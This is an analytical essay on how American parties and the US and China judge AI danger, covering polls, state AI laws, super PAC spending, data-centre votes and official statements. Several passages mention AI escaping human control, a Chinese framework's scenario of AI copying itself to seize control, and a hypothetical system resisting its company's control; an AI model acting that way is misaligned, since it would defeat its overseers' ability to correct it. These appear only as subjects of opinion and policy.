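Campaigners on opposite sides could truthfully report either that most Republicans would choose a ban or that fewer than one in five would. The sample included about 350 supporters of each party, so the 5-point gap could easily be due to chance, but the 17-point gap almost certainly isn't.

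The pattern partly fits solution aversion, since Republicans were more willing to accept safety rules than a ban on building, but they also supported some government action. When the institute described how the federal government was already working with companies to test advanced models, 65% of Republicans supported the testing, compared with 56% of Democrats. A bill in Congress that would require companies to run safety tests had the support of 72% of each party. The parties may have differed on the existing testing because a Republican president ran the government that was doing it, but the two questions differed in other ways too, so this is only a guess. A better test would describe one programme and randomly vary which president is said to have started it.

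### What sponsors want a poll to show

The AI Policy Institute campaigns for AI safety rules, so it benefits from showing that both parties want them. So does the Institute for Family Studies, which had publicly opposed federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI before it surveyed almost 6,200 Americans on the subject. Toscano and Stone (2026) say in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* that they tried to word their questions neutrally and that some respondents accused them of favouring the industry.

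Toscano and Stone found strong support for regulation among both Trump-aligned and Harris-aligned voters. About 80% of Americans wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children. 69% thought a company should face major penalties if its AI went rogue and shut down a power plant, and almost exactly the same share said so about an AI that convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide. Support for penalties tended to be higher in the five Republican-leaning states they studied closely than in the country as a whole. This fits the conjecture that legal liability appeals to people who dislike new regulators.

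Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment. They told each respondent about a Democratic or a Republican candidate with one randomly chosen position on AI, and asked whether that position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Both Trump and Harris voters favoured candidates who wanted companies to be liable for harm to children. Republicans nationally were close to neutral about candidates who would limit state regulation or speed up permits for data-centre power. Toscano and Stone acknowledge that people are poor judges of what would change their vote, but random assignment makes comparisons between positions more reliable than the totals for each one.

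Groups that work for a party have the opposite incentive. In December 2025 the campaign group Demand Progress published a poll about the same state laws. According to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*, 56% of Democrats and 62% of independents wanted Democratic leaders in Congress to block the Republican policy of stopping states from regulating AI. Toscano and Stone and Demand Progress all wanted states to stay free to regulate, but Toscano and Stone presented this as something voters of both parties supported, while Demand Progress presented it as a fight against Republicans. People who read only the press releases will learn more about the sponsor's strategy than about how far apart the parties are.

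### Which party people trust on AI

In early 2026, neither party had what political scientists call issue ownership of AI, meaning the public's habitual trust in one party over the other on a subject. In an NBC News poll from February and March, 20% of voters thought Republicans would handle AI better, 19% thought Democrats would, 33% said neither was good at it, and 24% saw little difference (The Washington Times, 2026). Each party scored lower on AI than either did on any other issue in the poll, according to NBC's account, reprinted by The Greek Courier (2026).

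Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reports an April poll that pressed voters to choose between the parties on AI. Democrats were chosen by 51% and Republicans by 46%. Among Republicans, 84% chose their own party. The AP-NORC poll let people say that they trusted neither party or both equally, and only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats said that their own party was better equipped to handle AI. Most of the party loyalty in the Fox result may therefore come from people who have no real preference and choose their own party by default.

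Democrats have since gained an advantage. The ABC poll found Americans roughly split between the parties in April 2026, but in October, 26% trusted Democrats more and 19% trusted Republicans more. In both months, about half trusted neither party. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* also found a Democratic lead in September. After the midterm elections, the co-founder of a Democratic group told the Associated Press that the issue had begun as a "jump ball" and that his party now led (*Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda*, 2026). His group had spent $6.5 million supporting candidates who wanted more AI regulation, so he had an interest in saying this. A 7-point lead is also modest when about half the country trusts neither party.

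Democrats and Republicans are far more divided over Trump's own handling of AI. In the October poll, 92% of Democrats disapproved of it. Among Republicans, 80% of those who identified with Trump's MAGA movement approved, as did 49% of the rest. About 6 in 10 Republicans identified with MAGA, so roughly 68% of all Republicans approved, at least 60 points more than among Democrats.

### AI beside climate change

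The table groups the main results by the judgment each comes closest to measuring. A positive gap means Democrats were more likely than Republicans to give the answer, and a negative gap means the reverse.

| Judgment | Poll, field dates and sample | Answer | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Reuters/Ipsos, 9–15 May 2023, 4,415 adults | AI could threaten humankind | 70%* | 60%* | −10 |
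| | UMass Amherst, April 2025, national sample | AI will threaten humanity's future | 53% | 60% | +7 |
| | Politico, 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 adults | Almost certain to destroy humanity | 17%* | 17%* | 0 |
| | Same poll | At least a moderate risk of this | 61%* | 72%* | +11 |
| | ABC/Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October 2026, 2,545 adults | High risk of human extinction | 24% | 40% | +16 |
| General concern | Pew, June 2026, national sample | More concerned than excited | 49% | 56% | +7 |
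| Urgency | AP-NORC, September 2026, national sample | AI is developing too fast | About half | About three-quarters | More than +20 |
| Remedy | UMass Amherst, April 2025 | Government should regulate AI strictly | 54% | 66% | +12 |
| | Annenberg, 16 June–19 July 2026, 1,320 adults | Government has done too little to regulate | 58% | 80% | +22 |
| | Politico, September 2026 | Pause AI development | 44%* | 58%* | +14 |
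| | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | Government is not doing enough to regulate | 54% | 80% | +26 |
| Trust | Pew, 24–30 March 2025, 3,605 adults | Trust the US to regulate AI effectively | 54% | 36% | −18 |
| | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | Approve of Trump's handling of AI | About 68% | At most 8% | About −60 |

*Voters for each party's presidential candidate in the previous election.

By comparison, the parties were more than 50 points apart on the basic facts of climate change in Gallup's March 2026 poll. No gap on AI danger comes close to that. The only gap in these polls that does is on a question about Trump, and almost any question about him would divide Americans that much.

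The gaps on AI danger look more like the climate gaps of 2001, which were between 11 and 20 points. Few people could have predicted from those numbers how far the parties would move apart within a decade, so a small gap on AI now may not stay small. The comparison is loose because Gallup asked about something scientists could already measure, while the AI polls asked about the future. A Republican who doubts that AI will cause extinction is making a forecast that many experts share.

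Climate change and AI differ more in how concerned the less worried party is than in the size of the gap between the parties. Only 28% of Republicans told Gallup that warming had begun, and 6% worried about it a great deal. On AI, 61% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, and 54% of Republicans thought the government wasn't doing enough. In Toscano and Stone's survey, 38% of parents feared what AI would do to their children's job prospects, while 21% worried about climate change on their children's behalf.

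Views on AI danger now differ by party, though they are not partisan in the way views on climate change are. Democrats are now more worried than Republicans on almost every measure, and the gaps on AI's pace and regulation exceed 20 points. The most ideological people have changed their views the most.

### How firmly people hold these opinions

Many Americans seem to see AI as a possible threat to humanity but a minor political issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction was likely did not name AI.

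Some of them may think that nothing can be done, or that prices and health care need attention first. But others had probably never considered the question until the pollster raised it. According to Zaller, people like this answer from whatever comes to mind, which in mid-September 2026 could easily have been the news. Politico's pollsters began their interviews just after Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and after a researcher there resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone. A poll taken in a week with less AI news might have found less fear in both parties.

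General views of AI are fairly stable over a few months, however. Annenberg interviewed more than 1,000 people twice, about four months apart, and the correlation between their two answers about AI's overall effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. That is close to the 0.66 correlation for how often they used AI, which people presumably know. Views of extinction may be less stable, since people have no experience of it to draw on, but Annenberg didn't ask about it.

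Asking voters to rank issues can also give a very different impression from asking them to rate each one. In an NBC exit poll reported in MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*, 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, far more than the 6% in Jain's poll. Part of the difference comes from data centres, which voters can see being built near their homes. Loss of control over AI isn't visible in this way, so most voters may still have thought little about it and be open to what their leaders say about it.

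## How AI regulation entered American party politics

American legislators cooperated on AI fairly easily while few voters were paying attention to it. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied state politics between 2019 and 2022 to find out what made that cooperation possible and what threatened it. They found that AI bills tended to divide the parties when they revived an older quarrel. AI has since become tied to several such quarrels, over political correctness, states' rights, electricity bills and billionaires, few of which concern whether an AI system could escape human control.

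### Four triggers

Jacobson and colleagues looked for four "partisan triggers", features of a debate that can set the parties against each other.

- **Problem definition** is what legislators say is wrong. Both parties dislike secrecy about how an AI system reaches its decisions, but talk of racial bias revives an old dispute.
- **Policy tools** are what a bill makes people do. Telling job applicants that a company uses AI is a mild requirement, while a ban or a new agency raises the question of how big government should be.
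- **Stakeholders** are the people who argue for and against a bill. Legislators may listen to a professor with an open mind but treat a civil rights group or a chamber of commerce as an ally or an opponent.
- **Policy area** is the field a bill seems to belong to, such as policing, schools or insurance, each with its own established alliances. Because AI touches many fields, campaigners can often choose the friendliest one, a tactic Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping".

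In December 2021, researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 of them, from 44 states, completed a survey. About two-thirds thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. They disagreed much more about how to regulate it and about its use by the police and the military.

| Answer | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
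| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 70% | 76% | 6 points |
| Risks outweigh benefits in personalized recommendations | 48% | 53% | 5 points |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating labour | 18% | 30% | 12 points |
| Prefer formal government regulation | 38% | 67% | 29 points |
| Risks outweigh benefits in police use | 18% | 51% | 33 points |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 29% | 65% | 36 points |

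Republicans were also 31 points less likely than Democrats to want the government to build up its own expertise in AI, and they gave much more weight to the views of private companies. The two parties were equally willing to consult academics on specific questions.

The disagreements in this survey are better established than the agreements. Only about 42 Democrats and 84 Republicans took part, so a gap between the parties would usually have to reach about 18 points to rule out chance. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a larger study, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, which surveyed about 500 local elected officials in 2022 and another 500 in 2023. Republicans and Democrats expected similar effects from AI but differed over regulation. Between the two surveys, support for regulating AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and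 from 75% to 84% among Democrats, halving the gap.

### Five votes in three states

Jacobson and colleagues also traced how three states passed AI laws. They count the two Illinois votes as one case.

| Vote | Main problem debated | What the law required | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Secret software that advises courts on releasing defendants | Public access to documents about the software | Bail industry in favour | Unanimous |
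| Illinois, 2019 | Privacy in video job interviews | Notice and consent | No witnesses in the House committee | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Racial bias in hiring | Reports on applicants' race | Some legislators objected to the burden on small firms | A small group of Republicans opposed |
| Colorado, 2021 | Racial discrimination in insurance | Insurers test their own systems and report | Insurers against civil rights and consumer groups | Party-line vote |
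| Colorado, 2022 | Several harms from facial recognition | A pause on purchases by police and schools | Six academics in favour, two industry witnesses against | Republicans split |

The Idaho bill at first required proof that the software was free of bias. When opponents denied that there was racial bias to correct, the Republican sponsor dropped that requirement and argued only for openness. He had help from an association of bail insurers, whose members lose business when courts release defendants without bail. An industry that AI threatens can therefore persuade Republicans to support regulation.

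Mild requirements helped in Idaho and Illinois, but they don't explain the votes in Colorado. Colorado's insurance law only required companies to test themselves, with no enforcement, yet it passed on a party-line vote. The state's facial recognition law stopped public bodies from buying a product and still won Republican votes. The witnesses and the policy area seem to have mattered more in Colorado, but the two bills differed in too many ways to tell which factor was decisive.

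About 2% of the legislators contacted answered the survey, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. The case studies cover only bills that became law, so they omit any that party conflict blocked. The research ends in 2022, and none of the bills concerned loss of control over AI. An analyst with four triggers to choose from can explain almost any vote afterwards, so the triggers are useful for describing what came next, but later events don't test them.

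### "Woke AI"

Researchers first used the phrase "AI safety" for the fear that an advanced system might develop its own aims and destroy civilization. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* describes how the phrase acquired other meanings. Specialists began to warn about bias in software for policing, lending and hiring. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, companies added guardrails to stop chatbots from producing falsehoods and hate speech. An image generator adjusted too strongly to avoid drawing only white professionals could portray America's founders as all Black. Many people on the right saw this as proof that AI had become "woke". Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, led an effort to redefine safety as the removal of such limits.

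Idaho legislators had reached agreement by taking bias out of the debate. The "woke AI" dispute added bias to the meaning of "AI safety", a phrase that had once referred to something else. A Republican who says he opposes "AI safety" may therefore be objecting to rules about speech and have no opinion about losing control of AI.

The Trump administration moved away from the phrase "AI safety". Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But in the AI Policy Institute's poll, Republicans supported government testing of advanced models more than Democrats did, so they may object more to the phrase than to the work it describes.

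### Who may make the rules

In 2025 the dispute turned to whether states could regulate AI at all. A budget bill before Congress would have barred state regulation for ten years, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Senators did not have to agree about AI to vote this way. A conservative who wanted his state to protect children and a liberal who wanted hers to prevent discrimination could both vote to keep their states free to act.

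That November, Republicans in Congress tried again to stop states from enforcing AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" ones from some broadband funds. The privacy group EPIC replied that a president has no power to cancel state laws (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*). Colorado backed down before any court ruled. In May 2026 its Democratic governor, Jared Polis, replaced the state's main AI law with one based on notice, a mild approach that had also united legislators in Illinois.

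The dispute over whether Congress should override state AI laws partly crossed party lines. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bill that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. The bill covers only developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it would bar new state rules in areas such as outside audits and incident reports. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah and a critic of the bill, says in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) that "three years is a lifetime in AI." He would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government and fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states.

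### September 2026

The parties' leaders mostly argued about remedies until September 2026, when Dario Amodei called for a slowdown and they began arguing about the danger itself. Trump rejected a slowdown and called the alarm a "hoax", a remark that Townhall's *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026) praised as leadership. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator who sits with the Democrats, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Some House Democrats asked the Republican speaker to delay a recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

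A ban is about the strongest policy tool, and many conservatives would distrust anything Sanders proposed. In Zaller's model, attentive Republicans who heard Trump call the danger a hoax and Sanders call for a ban would probably become less worried. The available polls can't show whether they did, because Pew and Annenberg, which repeat their questions word for word, had finished their 2026 interviews by July.

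The partisan cues were also not entirely one-sided. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and a leading voice of his populist supporters, spoke at the same anti-AI event in Washington as Sanders that week. *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that Democratic strategists had advised candidates not to antagonize pro-AI groups with more than $300 million to spend. But by September, Barack Obama wanted Democrats to campaign on regulating AI.

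### Populists and industry allies on the right

*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) divides American AI politics into six factions. Two of them, the "Tech Right" and the "MAGA Populists", compete for influence over Republicans.

The Tech Right includes venture capitalists such as Marc Andreessen. It expects AI to make everyone richer and argues that heavy regulation protects the largest companies from competition and helps China. It wants one national law because a small company can't easily follow fifty state laws. Trump's adviser David Sacks has warned that a reversal of AI investment could cause a recession. Townhall, a conservative site, argues that the public has been wrong in past panics and that executives who call for a slowdown may want rules that hurt their competitors. It accepts narrower limits, for example on chatbots that tell a troubled teenager how to harm herself.

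The populists believe big technology companies don't share the interests of Trump's voters. In *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Weigel (2025) quotes Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, who wants Trump to listen to parents, religious Americans and workers. Some populists also fear the technology itself. In October 2025, Bannon joined a public call for a ban on superintelligence (Transformer, *The AI midterms have already begun*, 2025).

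Both factions claim to speak for the same president's supporters, so a Republican voter can hear some people on his own side say that AI might destroy humanity and others say that this is nonsense. As long as that continues, disbelief in the danger will be a poor sign of party loyalty.

### AI ethics and AI safety on the left

Two groups of researchers and campaigners who both want AI companies restrained also disagree with each other. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) describe each group's complaints and warn that many people belong to neither.

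The ethics camp starts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions about jobs and credit, mistreatment of workers and damage to the environment. These fall hardest on people with little power. Its members see predictions of extinction as speculation without evidence. They think such predictions draw money and attention away from present victims and help companies advertise how powerful their products are.

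The safety camp answers that AI is improving unpredictably and that nobody knows how to make a very powerful system pursue human goals. If such a system could escape control, they argue, dealing only with bias would leave the larger danger unaddressed. They also complain that critics call them fearmongers or cultists instead of answering their arguments.

The two camps differ most over whether people will be able to build systems they can't control. The safety camp thinks they eventually will, while the ethics camp considers this very unlikely or impossible for the foreseeable future. Both think that companies take their responsibilities too lightly and that governments should regulate them, so the camps can support many of the same laws.

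The ethics camp's main concerns, race and inequality, already divide the parties, though neither camp is a wing of the Democratic Party. A safety campaign that adopted these concerns might gain allies on the left and lose Republicans, as the bias provisions did in the states. Gage finds that safety groups want both parties to take up the issue. The faction she calls "AI Populists", backed by technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors, wants Democrats to become the party that stands up to the industry. It thinks the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself.

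### AI as a midterm issue

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in the NBC exit poll called AI and data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to give one of these answers.

It doesn't follow that AI won the election for the Democrats. Voters could name several major factors, and someone who had already decided to vote Democratic might well have agreed that AI was one. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), which argues for light regulation, points out that AI came last among the issues in several NBC exit polls. In an October New York Times/Siena poll, fewer than 1% of respondents called AI the most important issue.

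Democratic candidates campaigned as if the subject would help them. No Democratic advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in the 2026 campaign, according to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), which draws on Politico's reporting. Another 387 attacked big technology companies. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said that "tech titans" were building bunkers while warning that their own AI could cause human extinction. A Democrat who hears this learns that the danger may be real and that billionaires are to blame, but a Republican might hear another Democratic attack on the rich and become less concerned, like the readers of the global-warming story about Zika.

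### What the AI money bought

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI policy. Leading the Future, whose funders include Andreessen and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, wants light national rules. Public First, backed by Anthropic, wants stricter ones. Each network supports candidates from both parties. Published totals for AI-related election spending differ by tens of millions of dollars.

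| Reported by | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* | $50.7 million | The two networks, primaries only |
| Gage | $72.3 million | Federal filings up to 6 November, including the AI Populists' groups |
| Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* | $79 million | A different tracker's count, across 68 House and Senate seats |
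| NDTV Profit (2026) | At least $117 million | $63 million by Public First's own count, plus at least $54 million for Leading the Future |

None of the published accounts reconciles the totals, which cover different groups and dates and come partly from official filings and partly from the groups themselves. Federal filings also miss some of the money. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on the race for governor of Florida, which is not a federal election. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) explains that the group's nonprofit arm can run "issue ads" without naming its donors. Other money falls outside both networks, including the $65 million that, according to Güldağ's *ABD’de ara seçimin merkezine ‘yapay zeka’ oturacak*, Meta set aside for state elections.

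The largest fight was a June Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent about $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

In November, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates for Congress won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. These totals are weak evidence of which policy voters preferred, because Leading the Future mostly chose safe seats. Gage counts three competitive general-election races that Leading the Future entered, and it lost all three. Public First's Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost. All 10 candidates whom the AI Populists' groups opposed in November lost, but most were Republicans, and Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans that year. A group that had backed Democrats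 for reasons unrelated to AI would also have done well.

Public First hoped for champions in both parties, but most of its champions are now Democrats. Industry leaders' personal donations also reflect this partisan divide. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and his business partner gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and that Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas alone.

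### Votes about electricity and land

Voters rejected data centres even more clearly than they rejected Republicans. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* counts 41 local measures in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio, and reports that the industry won only one. A later count in Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* reports that the industry lost 44 of 45. The measures included outright bans, limits on energy use and advisory votes, so trackers could reasonably disagree about which to count. Such measures are most likely to reach the ballot where opponents are already organized, so these places aren't representative of the country.

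These votes crossed party lines. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans didn't want a new data centre in their area, even as they voted for Republican candidates. Some Republican leaders followed their voters rather than Trump. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had wanted his state to be the centre of AI development, announced a halt to new permits but still lost.

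But people can oppose a data centre without fearing AI. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed having one in their community. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% the quality of life nearby and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry, and that group includes people worried about jobs or chatbots as well as any who fear loss of control. Conversely, someone who fears superintelligence might accept a data centre for the tax revenue.

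In the exit polls, voters who thought AI would do more harm than good were also more opposed to data centres, though "harm" could mean anything from lost jobs to extinction.

Blocking data centres is also a poor remedy for the danger, and a politician who does it may satisfy voters without making loss of control any less likely. The Center for AI Safety points out that a company refused permission in one state can build in another state or abroad, and that engineers can make AI more capable without more computing power.

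The ballot measures are better evidence about how politicians behave. Several politicians changed their minds within a year because voters cared about something visible near their homes. Voters can't see loss of control over AI in the same way, so it may not put the same pressure on politicians.

### Are AI companies becoming partisan symbols?

A company becomes a partisan symbol when people judge it by the party it seems to belong to. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of the reputations of well-known American companies, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). The gaps also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X, among others.

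Anthropic's gap was only 1 point, although the company had angered the Trump administration by refusing to let the government use its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Perhaps Republicans' growing warmth towards AI companies offset their dislike of that refusal. The exception suggests that people don't yet associate every AI company with the same party. Anthropic may also be a useful source of warnings, because Republicans and Democrats have about equal reason to dismiss it.

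That advantage may not last. The poll came before the midterms, in which Public First's money helped elect mostly Democrats. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in Public First's network. Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the use of its donations in elections, but many voters will never hear about that condition.

The scores measure trust in companies rather than belief in danger, but that trust could affect how people receive a warning. If OpenAI reported that one of its systems was resisting control, Republicans might believe it more readily than Democrats, who could suspect the company of advertising. As with Pew's figures on general concern, the gap opened after Trump returned to office, so it may shrink or reverse under a president less friendly to the industry.

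### The parties since the midterms

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats haven't agreed on how to use their majorities. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely speaker, has not ruled out a special House committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose it because they would lose control of the subject. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over a rival who had backed a joint committee on AI. Senator Ed Markey joked about how many subpoenas the party would send to technology companies.

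Cooperation between the parties has continued on some bills and become harder on others. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from the electricity costs of data centres. The law firm also finds some support in both parties for mandatory "kill switches" and even for bans on superintelligence. But ten days after the vote, Trahan rewrote her bill with Obernolte so that it would not override stronger state laws. The change probably pleases Democrats, but it removes much of what the industry hoped to gain.

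In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin argues that AI is less partisan in Congress than Trump's position suggests. He names the Republican senators Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn as leaders of efforts to regulate it. But Trump can veto any bill, and even if every Democrat voted to override him, they would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to join them. Wiblin expects the widest agreement on measures aimed at China, such as tighter controls on chip exports and better protection against the theft of American models. A legislator can support both without believing that people might lose control of AI.

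## How national rivalry affects judgments of AI danger

If no one is safe unless both the United States and China hold back, agreement between the American parties isn't enough. The two governments would also have to agree with each other while competing to build the more powerful technology.

Rivalry between two countries could prevent them from agreeing about AI danger in several ways. People in the two countries may fear AI to different degrees, which would leave one government under less pressure to act. Each government may dismiss the other's warnings as an attempt to slow it down. Or both governments may accept that the danger is real but think falling behind would be worse.

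| Obstacle | Evidence that would show it | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Publics differ in how much they fear AI | People in different countries answer the same question about losing control differently, even after researchers allow for age, education and survey method | Experience of the technology, or better information |
| Governments discount a rival's warning | People believe a warning less when researchers attribute it to a rival country | The same warning from a trusted source, or one that costs the rival something |
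| Governments rank falling behind as worse | Those who rate the danger highly refuse to slow down alone, but would do so if the rival did too | An agreement that binds both sides and that each can check |

### What people want in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025. Average agreement that AI requires regulation was well above the midpoint of the scale in every country. Respondents also chose which they preferred from pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

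Across the seven countries, people chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first (roughly 56% to 44%). They also preferred government control to company control and international rules to national ones, but only by about three points each. The table gives the results for China, the United States, two European countries and India.

| Country (sample) | Support for regulating AI | Safety or innovation | International or national rules |
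|---|---|---|---|
| China (2,036) | Among the highest | Leans to safety, not statistically significant | National |
| United States (2,012) | Among the highest | Safety, strongly | No clear preference |
| United Kingdom (2,029) | Among the highest | Safety, strongly | International |
| Germany (2,010) | Somewhat lower | Safety, strongly | International |
| India (2,060) | Among the lowest | Safety, modestly | International |

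Chinese respondents strongly supported regulation but had only a weak preference for safety over innovation. People may support AI regulation because it would help the industry grow or restrain unpopular companies, so support for regulation is a poor measure of fear. The Chinese preference for safety was in the same direction as the other results and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.072, against a threshold of 0.05), so it is not evidence of indifference to safety.

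Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may put more weight on growth because their countries have large AI industries and are at an earlier stage of development. If so, the difference would have little to do with rivalry. Rivalry is a more plausible explanation for the answers about international rules. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, were the only countries of the seven where people did not prefer international rules. But people in large, powerful countries might be reluctant to accept international authority on any subject. Researchers could test whether rivalry matters by asking people in each country about a treaty and randomly varying whether it would also bind the other country.

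People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable favoured safety more strongly, while left–right ideology made no difference. But the ideology result combines seven countries, where "left" and "right" mean different things, so it could easily hide a division within one of them, such as the party gap on AI regulation in American polls. Respondents with high incomes, advanced education and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than others. If officials resemble that group, a government may be less cautious than its public.

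None of these questions measures fear of losing control of AI. The proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. A person could welcome all three uses but still fear a future system that nobody can correct. Another person might expect AI to take her job but regard loss of control as science fiction. A country can therefore be optimistic about AI in general and still take the risk of losing control seriously.

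The comparison between countries also relies on online panels, which tend to miss people with poor internet access, a larger group in India than in Germany. The researchers matched each sample to the national population by age, gender and education, but this doesn't make villagers who have internet access representative of those who don't.

Respondents in China may also be wary of criticizing official policy. This probably affects their answers about whether governments or companies should be in charge more than their choices between safety and innovation, since the Chinese government says it wants both. The survey format also gives them some protection, because each proposal combined three features and nobody had to explain a choice.

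Translation causes subtler confusion because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. The word could suggest protection from crime or foreign attack as easily as protection from a faulty machine. This is why one English account of remarks by President Xi Jinping refers to AI "safety risks" and another account of the same remarks refers to "security risks".

### What Chinese and American officials say

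Xi repeatedly said in the autumn of 2026 that AI must stay under human control. At the White House in September, he said that the United States and China had the ability and the responsibility to "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control" (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)), and he made the same point in November. His foreign minister, Wang Yi, repeated it in October and called for rules and standards that could apply worldwide (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)).

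People can agree that AI should stay "under human control" whether or not they expect it to escape. A Chinese official could also use the phrase mainly to mean that the state should control AI companies. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese national standards committee issued in 2024, is more specific. It lists among future risks an AI that copies itself and tries to seize control from humans. That year Andrew Yao, a Chinese computer scientist and Turing Award winner, joined Western colleagues in Beijing in a statement that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Scientists' statements don't commit a government, but they show that the idea of AI escaping human control is familiar in China and that people there can discuss it openly.

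American officials have sent more contradictory signals. Two months after calling the alarm about AI a "hoax", Trump said it had harmful elements that required careful management (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was to lead the American side in the talks with China, has been more explicit than either president. He said the talks could cover responses to autonomous AI agents that nobody can control, as well as the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to groups outside government (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

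| Judgment | Chinese officials | American officials |
|---|---|---|
| Is the danger real? | AI must always stay under human control | Trump has dismissed the alarm but acknowledged harmful elements; Bessent has named uncontrollable agents |
| Is it urgent? | No date or threshold for action | No reason to slow down |
| What should be done? | Shared global rules, with a central role for the United Nations | No global regulation; voluntary controls and a channel for reporting incidents |
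| Who can be trusted? | The United States should stop erecting barriers to technology | The United States should keep its lead over China |

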